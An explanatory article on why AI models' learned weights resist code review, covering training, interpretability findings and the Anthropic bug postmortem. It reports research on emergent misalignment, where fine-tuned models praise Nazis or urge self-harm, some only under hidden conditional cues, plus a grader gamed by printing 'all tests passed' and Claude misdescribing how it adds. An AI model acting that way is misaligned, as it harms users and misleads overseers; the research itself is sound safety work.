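# Why large AI models resist code review, and what testing replaces it

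## Source code, code review and what a model is made of

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. A model consists mainly of an ordinary program and a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A competent programmer can read the essential part of the program in an afternoon. An automatic process called training sets the numbers. The program is much the same from one model to the next. What a model writes when someone asks it for medical advice or a piece of software depends mostly on the numbers.

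Engineers have long checked programs by having someone read the code before they trust it. For a large AI model, this review covers the code but hardly any of the numbers the model learned in training, so companies and regulators rely on testing, monitoring and certification instead. Code review is limited in this way because of what a reviewer does when reading code and what a model consists of.

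### What a code reviewer does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) defines code review as a process in which "a person looks directly at the code to find issues". Under Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, that person reads every changed line and judges whether the business logic (the rules the program exists to carry out) is correct. NASA has assessors check safety-critical source code at each inspection against a list of conditions, including that no single event or action may set off an identified hazard.

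A small example shows the method. Suppose a lender's policy is to approve a loan if the applicant's yearly income is at least three times the yearly repayment, and otherwise to decline it. A programmer turns this into three lines:

```
if income > 3 * repayment:
    return "approve"
return "decline"
```

The reviewer reads the first line as a rule and then follows the control flow, the order in which the computer carries out the lines. If the comparison holds, the program returns "approve" and stops. Otherwise, it continues to the last line. Each of these two paths corresponds to a clause of the policy, but the comparison is wrong because "at least three times" includes exactly three times and `>` excludes it. The program therefore wrongly refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 and repayments of 10,000. Adding one character on line one, to change `>` to `>=`, fixes the error.

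Reviewers can check this code largely because the words `income` and `repayment` refer to things in the world, and because somebody chose the number 3 and can explain why. Reading the code also covers every possible applicant, whereas a tester who tried a thousand incomes could easily miss the one exactly on the boundary. Real programs can run to millions of lines, and reviewers do miss faults in them, but they can divide the work because a well-built program consists of parts that make sense when read separately.

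### What a language model consists of

The smallest complete example of a language model is *microgpt*, a single 200-line Python file by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model on about 32,000 first names and then runs it to produce new ones, such as "karia" and "vialan". Its design is close to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the large commercial models still follow the same plan.

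A model of this kind handles text as tokens, the units a program splits the text into. Microgpt has a vocabulary of 27 tokens, one for each letter and one that marks the beginning and end of a name. Commercial models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, which are whole words and pieces of words.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In microgpt, the program first looks up a list of 16 numbers for the current letter in a table, then adds another 16 numbers for the letter's position in the name. The result goes into a layer, a block of arithmetic with two halves. In one half, called attention, the program scores each letter so far for its relevance to the current one and mixes in its numbers in proportion to the score. Attention is the only part of the network where information passes from one letter to another. In Karpathy's example, the name "emma", the "e"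 might get a high score at the second "m" because it is a vowel, and this affects the guess at what follows.

The other half of the layer contains 64 neurons. A neuron is a single computing unit that outputs one number. In microgpt it multiplies each of its 16 inputs by a parameter, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16})$$

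Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are parameters, and $a$ is the neuron's activation. More generally, an activation is the number, or list of numbers, that part of the network produces on a given input. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations differ for every input. More multiplication turns the 64 activations back into a list of 16 numbers and then into 27 scores, one for each possible next token. The program converts the scores to probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. It adds the token to the name and runs the forward pass again, repeating this until it draws the end marker.

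Microgpt has 4,192 parameters: 2,048 in the neurons, 1,024 in attention, and 1,120 in the tables for letters, positions and final scores. According to Karpathy's figures, large models have more than 100 layers and use lists of more than 10,000 numbers, compared with microgpt's single layer and lists of 16 numbers.

### How little code it takes

Inference code is the ordinary program that loads the parameters and performs this arithmetic. It takes up about 60 of the 200 lines in Karpathy's *microgpt* file, and most of the others deal with training. In *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) wrote inference code for GPT-2, a model that people had really used, in about one or two typed pages of text. The network design itself took 600 bytes. Carlini remarks that the program has essentially everything needed to run a modern network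 except the weights.

Newer models need slightly more code. Karpathy also wrote a C program that runs Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. SourceForge's *llama2.c* lists the program at 700 lines, while Inference Lineage's *Repos*, a guide to such programs, gives about 973 for the same file.

These are stripped-down versions. A company that serves millions of users adds a great deal of code to group requests, spread the model over many processors and store the numbers more compactly. Karpathy goes through these additions one by one and judges that none of them alters the core algorithm. They are also ordinary software, so a reviewer can read them and find real faults.

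The inference code does not show a reviewer what the model will write. Karpathy points out that a user can replace the file of names with city names or short poems, and the model will produce those instead, with no change to the rest of the program. Someone who had memorized the 60 lines could not tell from them which of these models was running. NIST likewise says that the usual engineering practices suit source code that defines a model's design, but that the final weights exist only after training. It warns that some models may be so complex that no one can easily inspect them thoroughly.

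### Why length is not the main obstacle

A large model has too many parameters for a person to read. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in a note on one of Karpathy's lectures, calculates that the 70 billion parameters of a Llama model fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A person who read one parameter per second without stopping would need about 2,200 years to finish. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the largest models in the trillions of parameters, and reading a single trillion at the same rate would take nearly 32,000 years.

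These figures are slightly misleading, because a faster reader would not understand the model either. The 4,192 parameters of microgpt take only 70 minutes to read at the same pace, but they are a long run of positive and negative decimals, and a reader who finishes them still cannot say which names the model tends to produce. Carlini found that GPT-2's weights are stored as one 32-bit number after another, with nothing to mark where one table stops and the next begins, so a program has to know the size of each table in advance.

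The deeper problem is that a single parameter has no meaning on its own. In the loan rule, the 3 multiplies a repayment. In a neuron, a parameter of, say, −0.31 multiplies the seventh number in a list. What that number stands for depends on earlier parameters, and how the product affects the output depends on later ones. If we double the 16 parameters going into one neuron in microgpt and halve the 16 going out, all 32 numbers change but the model gives exactly the same output on every input, because $\max(0, 2z) = 2\max(0, z)$ and the two changes cancel. So a programmer couldn't usefully label −0.31 the way they could write "lender's income multiple" beside the 3.

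### Emergent behaviour

The names that microgpt produces have regularities. Karpathy mentions that names often start with a consonant, that "qu" tends to stay together, and that three consonants in a row are rare. Nobody typed these rules, and no parameter is dedicated to any one of them. This is emergent behaviour, which arises from many parts acting together and which an inspector will not find in any single part. In the loan program, by contrast, an inspector can find the refusal on line three.

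Researchers also call an ability "emergent" when it appears unexpectedly as models grow, for instance when small models fail at a kind of arithmetic problem and a larger one of the same design succeeds. This is a separate claim from the one about parts. Even if an ability improved smoothly and predictably with size, there would still be no place in the network where a reviewer could read it.

### Black-box and white-box access

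What an inspector can attempt depends on their access to the model. An inspector with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial chatbot, can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and activations. The developer has white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters.

White-box access lets researchers study a model in ways that are rarely possible in other sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this field, which tries to explain networks from the inside, has exact measurements and perfectly repeatable experiments. Researchers can also change a parameter, which alters the network from then on, or overwrite an activation during one forward pass and see how the output shifts. Quanta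 Magazine compares the full set of readings to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

In public debate, "black box" often means, more loosely, something that nobody understands. A model can be a black box in this looser sense even when an inspector has every number in it, because the inspector may still be unable to predict what it will do.

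### What it means that nobody understands a model

Some computer scientists object to the claim that no human fully understands a large model. Robin Hill's *Bigger than a Blackbox* responds to an article that claimed "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Hill replies that we know exactly how they work, and that a network is a "number-crunching white box". In Hill's view, the sense of mystery comes from a false expectation. People open up a network that recognises dogs and hope to find one unit for the wet nose and another for the fur, but there is no reason why a system that started from pixels should divide dogs up as people do.

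Hill is right about the arithmetic. Every multiplication in a forward pass can be inspected, and anyone with enough paper could redo it by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, and they use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr to identify what researchers don't know. Researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level, which is the multiplying and adding. They mostly lack an understanding of the level above, which is the procedure that the arithmetic carries out.

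Their test for understanding is compression. Someone who understands a swinging pendulum can replace a long table of its positions with one equation and a starting point, which reproduce the table and extend it. The loan rule passes the same test because its three lines replace an endless list of applicants and outcomes. Nobody has a comparably short description of a large language model. The only description that reliably gives its behaviour is the 140-gigabyte model itself, and running it on one input guarantees nothing about its output for the next. In that sense no one comprehends the model, even though people know its arithmetic completely.

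Researchers disagree about whether such a description exists, and neither side has proved its view. The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that it does in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Ball borrows the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to carry out all the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people can understand the procedures networks learn when they generalise to new data, and they think their field is hopeless if they are wrong. Ball still expects engineers to make models fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, without ever explaining them fully.

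Code review needs more than predictability, though, and on this point Hill's argument counts against Hill's own reassuring conclusion. A reviewer compares a program with a requirement, and people write requirements in human terms, such as "approve if income is at least three times the repayment" or "do not help anyone build a weapon". If a network's internal divisions do not match human concepts, a reviewer with a complete and correct account of them would still have to translate it into human terms before comparing it with the requirement.

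## How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A programmer who writes the loan rule decides what each line does, whereas the developer of a language model decides how to score the model's output. An automatic process then adjusts the parameters to improve the score, so nobody chooses the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers have worked out the full procedure for a few small networks and fragments of it for large ones, and what they find often looks nothing like what a person would have written.

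### Training step by step

A language model starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are worthless. The training program takes a piece of text, such as the name "emma", and runs a forward pass on the first letter. It then looks up the probability $p$ that the network gave to the letter that really comes next, and converts it into a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was:

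$$L = -\ln p$$

If the network gives "m" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. A network like microgpt that starts by giving 27 tokens equal probability has an initial loss of ln 27, or about 3.30.

Next, the program works out for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone grew slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and a method called backpropagation computes it in a single sweep backwards through the network. The program then moves every parameter a small distance in whichever direction lowers the loss:

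$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and predicts $y = wx$. If $w$ is 0.5 and $x$ is 2, the prediction is 1. Suppose the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then 4, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $2(y-3)x = -8$, so a larger $w$ would lower it. With a learning rate of 0.05, the program raises $w$ to 0.9. The prediction becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44.

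This procedure is called gradient descent. To train a large language model, the program repeats it a great many times on fresh text, changing billions of parameters slightly at each step.

The developer supplies the network's design, the text and the loss, but no instructions for predicting well and no rules of grammar, arithmetic or medicine. Gradient descent tends to move towards parameters that lower the loss, whether or not anyone had them in mind. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives an example in the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To put a high probability on "An" instead of "A", the network must already have selected a word that begins with a vowel. Looking one word ahead lowers the loss, so training favours it even though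 no programmer wrote a step for it.

Before release, developers train the model further with other scores. They fine-tune it on chosen examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a grader rewards the better ones. A reward is a single number, so it contains even less information about how to produce a good answer than a written example does. Anthropic describes the strategies its models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

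### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the rule that a result is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A stairwell light with a switch on each floor follows it. A programmer would write `return x1 != x2`, and a reviewer would approve the line at a glance. The following network computes the same rule with two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
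$$y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Engineers call the function $\max(0, z)$ a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can check all of them:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network is correct, but no single part of it contains the rule "exactly one input is on". The neuron $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, and $h_2$ responds only when both are. The outputs would be 0, 1, 1 and 2 without $h_2$, and 0, 0, 0 and −2 without $h_1$. The rule appears only when the last line combines the two neurons. A person picked the network's tidy numbers for teaching, and gradient descent from a random start would usually end with messier ones.

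Now swap the two neurons. Then double everything going into the one that is now first and halve its output weight, and do the reverse to the other:

$$g_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$$
$$g_2 = \max(0,\ 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)$$
$$y = -g_1 + 2g_2$$

This network gives the same four answers, but all eight parameters have changed. The original file would read 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, and the new one 2, 2, −2, 0.5, 0.5, 0, −1, 2. A reviewer who compared the files line by line, as reviewers do with two versions of a program, would find a complete rewrite even though the two networks behave identically. Changing a single parameter can also change the rule a network computes. If we change only the final −2 in the original network to −1, the output for two "on" inputs becomes 1, and the network now computes ordinary "or".

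Larger networks have far more of this freedom. The 64 neurons of microgpt can be arranged in about $10^{89}$ different orders, even before any rescaling. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same freedom to reorder in image-recognition networks and in attention. Researchers have built algorithms that match up the neurons of two separately trained networks before comparing them. This removes the differences due only to ordering, but someone still has to work out what the remaining differences do.

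### Addition on a dial

A person chose the numbers in the exclusive-or network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead started with a network that gradient descent had produced and worked out its procedure. They trained a one-layer network of the same general type as GPT-2 to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total reaches 113. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`.

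The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with 40,000 passes through that set. It then got nearly all the pairs left out of training right, so it couldn't simply have stored the answers.

What it had acquired was trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on

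$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For example, on a 12-hour clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so $w$ is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, we turn the hand through 240 degrees and then another 210. The total of 450 degrees is one full turn plus 90, so the hand points at 3. The formula gives the same answer by scoring every hour. For $c = 3$ the angle is 30 × (15 − 3), or 360 degrees, and its cosine is 1, the highest possible value. The neighbouring hours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

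The gap between 1 and 0.87 is narrow, and on a dial with 113 positions it would almost vanish. The network widens the gap by using several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose we add a second dial on which each hour is 150 degrees. The correct answer, 3, scores 1 again, for a total of 2, but the answers 2 and 4 score −0.87 on the new dial, so their totals drop to zero. The next-highest total is now 1, for the answers 1 and 5. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five speeds.

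Their evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five speeds from the computation, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed everything else, performance slightly improved. This counts as understanding under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's compression test, because one formula replaces more than 200,000 parameters. But a research team had to work to recover what a programmer would write in one short line, and the team already knew which task the network performed.

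Other networks do the same task differently. Later researchers found a method they named "pizza", in contrast to the "clock" that adds angles, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On our dial, the point between 8 and 7 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the network works out the answer from that. The training settings affect which method appears, and a single network can contain both. McCracken and colleagues argue that both carry out one broader scheme, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers and the network picks the one the groups have in common. They tested this on networks of one to four layers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on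 Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds with pictures of numbers. So there may be some regularity in what gradient descent finds, but an inspector who has decoded one network can't assume that the next one uses the same steps.

A learned procedure can also have gaps that no line of text would reveal. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that Quirke and Barez had trained to add five-digit numbers. It failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where carrying a 1 from the last column causes a chain of further carries. Like the missing `=` in the loan rule, this is an error in an unusual case, but the network has no line of code to correct.

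### How Claude adds two-digit numbers

These networks only do addition, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, learned arithmetic along with everything else. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces which of the model's internal features influence which others when it works out sums such as 36 + 59.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel routes that a model uses to add two numbers that total 95. One produces a rough estimate of the total. The other handles only the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and raises the scores of answers ending in 5. A reviewer of the paper compares this to a memorised multiplication table. Neither route is sufficient alone, but any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a reasonably close estimate together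 with the last digit gives 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" on its own. These are separate skills in training. Training on text with worked sums rewards a good description of carrying, while training on text with answers rewards the right number, however the network arrives at it.

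The tracing method leaves part of the computation unexplained, so Claude's arithmetic may involve more than the two routes. The result also concerns sums that the model does without writing out its working. Written steps become input for later tokens and can affect the answer. Still, the finding means that reviewers can't rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. Comments in ordinary software can be wrong too, but a reviewer can check them against the code.

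### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Dial arithmetic and two-route addition are unexpected ways of doing something that the developers wanted. Training can also produce abilities that nobody predicted, which are "emergent" in the other sense of the word. *Emergence* (2025) recounts how Jason Wei and colleagues defined this sense precisely in 2022. An ability is emergent if models do no better than chance at a task until they reach a certain size, when their results rise far above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. If such jumps are real, a developer can't find out what a large model will be able to do by testing a small one.

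Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score the tests. For example, a task might have a ten-digit answer and give credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others, passes with probability $q^{10}$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 3%, which is barely visible on a graph. The pass rate then reaches 35% when $q$ is 0.9 and 90% when $q$ is 0.99, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size becomes a jump from 0 to 1 as soon as someone sets a pass mark.

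Nanda and colleagues saw a similar change in their network, but it came with longer training instead of greater size. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 rounds, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was in place at each point, and they saw it build up gradually well before the jump. The sudden improvement came late, while training was removing the parameters that had memorised individual pairs.

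The argument from scoring has not ended the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss rather than their size. They found that certain abilities appear once loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with continuous scores. Lu and colleagues take a third view, that the supposedly new abilities come from combining memory, knowledge of language and skill at using examples in the prompt. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites studies in which an ability counts as emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, even if the ability grew steadily.

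Schaeffer and colleagues established that a sharp rise on a graph is poor evidence of a sharp change in the network. This is only partly reassuring, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a developer who wants to know when a model will start writing working programs, or working malware, cares about the pass rate. A smooth measure helps to forecast that rate only if someone has thought of the ability beforehand and knows which measure tracks it.

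### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn about it. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised Nazis, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or told users to electrocute themselves. The team called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers and users intend. Before publishing, they described the experiment to experts, who found the result highly unexpected.

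*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control experiments. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did one fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The insecure code in that control was nearly the same as in the original experiment, so the difference in behaviour seemed to come from what the examples implied about whoever was answering.

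The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. A commenter on *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) noted that the lower figure was about the same as the 5.2% from a version of GPT-4o that had only lost its resistance to harmful requests. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned on much the same test after fine-tuning on harmless but odd tastes in art, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological preferences. A rate of around 5% may therefore show only that fine-tuning on strange material has disturbed the model.

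Turner and colleagues found much larger effects in follow-up experiments, which fine-tuned open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. A 32-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 18% and 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a similar model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The same commenter objected that bad advice is much more similar to the test questions than computer code is, so the models had to generalise less. The researchers replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from telling someone to murder their husband.

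In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and added wrong answers in eight other fields, from law to car maintenance. Training on the wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same requests did not. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. It appeared again when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers without showing the model any examples. On the whole, this is good evidence that the effect is real, though the original rates were modest.

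The control with educational requests has held up less well. Nadaf tried it on a 14-billion-parameter model and found misalignment in 4.5% to 8.0% of answers, against 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary insecure code, the reverse of the original pattern. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on the educational data and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training requests.

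Dubiński and colleagues' larger finding is that a model can look cured on standard questions and still give misaligned answers to other prompts. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as would happen if a few bad examples slipped into a large training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When told to format its answers as a piece of Python text, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another test they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user claimed to be bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A programmer who wanted this behaviour would have to write a condition that mentions fish, which a reviewer could find. Here, training produced the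 condition as a side effect of which recipes were bad.

Several groups have looked inside the models for an explanation. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks them down into about two million features. One feature that rose sharply in the misaligned models normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Raising it artificially in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models made bad answers rarer. In their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad code lowers the loss by making a bad character's answers more likely, and the model takes on the character's other behaviour too. Fine-tuning on around 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly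 all of the misalignment on the team's standard questions, although work by Dubiński and colleagues gives reason to distrust a fix tested only on such questions.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature associated with the model's usual helpful manner. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened this feature, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1%. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf located a small set of directions in a model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the experiment does not show that this behaviour can be separated from broader misalignment. It also covers only one model.

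In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, before any harmful training. Closer questions drew worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were across 12 combinations of model and data. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character, because they argue that such a change should show up more or less everywhere. They also found that, with the same content, examples written as requests for advice caused significantly more misalignment than examples written as code. When they took the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

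These results fit well with the fishing-trip experiment and count against the idea that a single switch inside the network makes it evil. They don't rule out that characters play some part, since a character could be easier to bring out in some contexts than in others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites another explanation, from Minegishi and colleagues, who blame superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. On this view, strengthening one feature also strengthens others that share its neurons.

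*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests, with four models, whether the problem can be prevented by including more examples of well-behaved AI in the text used for the first stage of training. The extra text improved how the models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matching controls on the same requests with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. The researchers consider the cause an open question. The rival explanations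 make different predictions, but each is based on a different mix of models, data and training settings, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

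## What a review of the code and the training data can show

People wrote or chose almost everything around the procedure inside a large model, including the code and the training data, though nobody wrote the procedure itself. A reviewer can read all of this human-made material and find real faults in it.

| Material | Faults a reader can find | What reading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A wrong formula for the loss, or a reward for the wrong thing | Which procedure training will produce |
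| Inference code | A step that drops a token or loads the wrong file | What the model writes when the code works |
| System prompt: standing instructions that a company puts ahead of each conversation | Contradictions, outdated facts, a password | Whether the model will comply |
| Filters: programs that block certain requests or answers | A missing rule, or a filter that nobody switched on | What gets past a filter that is itself a trained model |
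| Tool permissions: what a model may do, such as open files or send email | Access that the task doesn't need | How the model uses the access it has |
| Training data | Private details, wrong answers, malicious examples | What the model learns from all the examples together |

Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, but the grading code only checks whether the output contains the words "all tests passed". The model can earn full marks by printing those words. A reviewer who reads the grading code can find this flaw before training starts, which takes much less work than discovering it in the finished model.

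A system prompt is easier to read than program code, but the inference code processes an instruction such as "Do not give medical advice" as more text at the start of the input, not as a rule. The instruction shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and no line of the program checks whether the answer complies.

Reviewers can be more certain about what a model can do when they check its tool permissions. If the program around a model can't send email or run other programs, the model can't send email, whatever its parameters contain. If the program requires a person to confirm every payment above $100, a reviewer can check that condition the same way they would check the loan rule. Reviewers can be less certain as permissions grow, because a model that can run any command on a computer has many ways to send an email.

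### When the fault lies in ordinary code

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the model, not to the model's parameters.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A separate configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

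The remaining bug was harder to find. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

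This bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same source code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. A reviewer could have read every line and found nothing wrong, because the error arose when the compiler translated the code for a particular chip.

Anthropic admits its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. When a fault in the code makes a language model pick a wrong token, the model can continue with a plausible sentence, so the fault may look like a slightly worse answer. An ordinary program that picks a wrong value may crash or print an obviously wrong result, which helps engineers find the fault. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company fixed all three bugs without retraining any model. It also replaced the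 shortcut with an exact method and added a check for unexpected characters.

### Why line coverage says so little

Engineers often measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during at least one test, and some certification rules require it. Testing the loan rule with one rich applicant and one poor one is enough to run all three of its lines. Those two tests would still miss the error at exactly three times the repayment, so full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. Low coverage is more informative. If every test applicant is rich, the line that declines people never runs, so the tester knows to try a poor applicant next.

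Line coverage gives almost no such guidance for a neural network. The program performs the same multiplications in the same order for a question about gardening as for one about explosives, so a single input runs nearly every line of the forward pass. In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, the input (0, 0) runs all three lines and gives the right answer, 0. The faulty version, which computes ordinary "or" because its last parameter is −1 instead of −2, also passes this test with full coverage.

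*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured how much of the code ran when 15 neural networks were given random inputs. The networks did jobs such as recognising images, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten inputs ran every line of code for every network, and one was enough for most of them.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A tester chooses a threshold $t$ and calculates

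$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

The researchers scaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded a threshold $t$ of 0.75. The ten inputs that had run every line of code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. The researchers assumed that each neuron tends to respond to its own property of the input, so an inactive neuron represents an untested rule. In their example, a network has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and it goes wrong only when both are active. Ordinary test pictures would rarely reveal this error because few show a red nose, such as a clown's.

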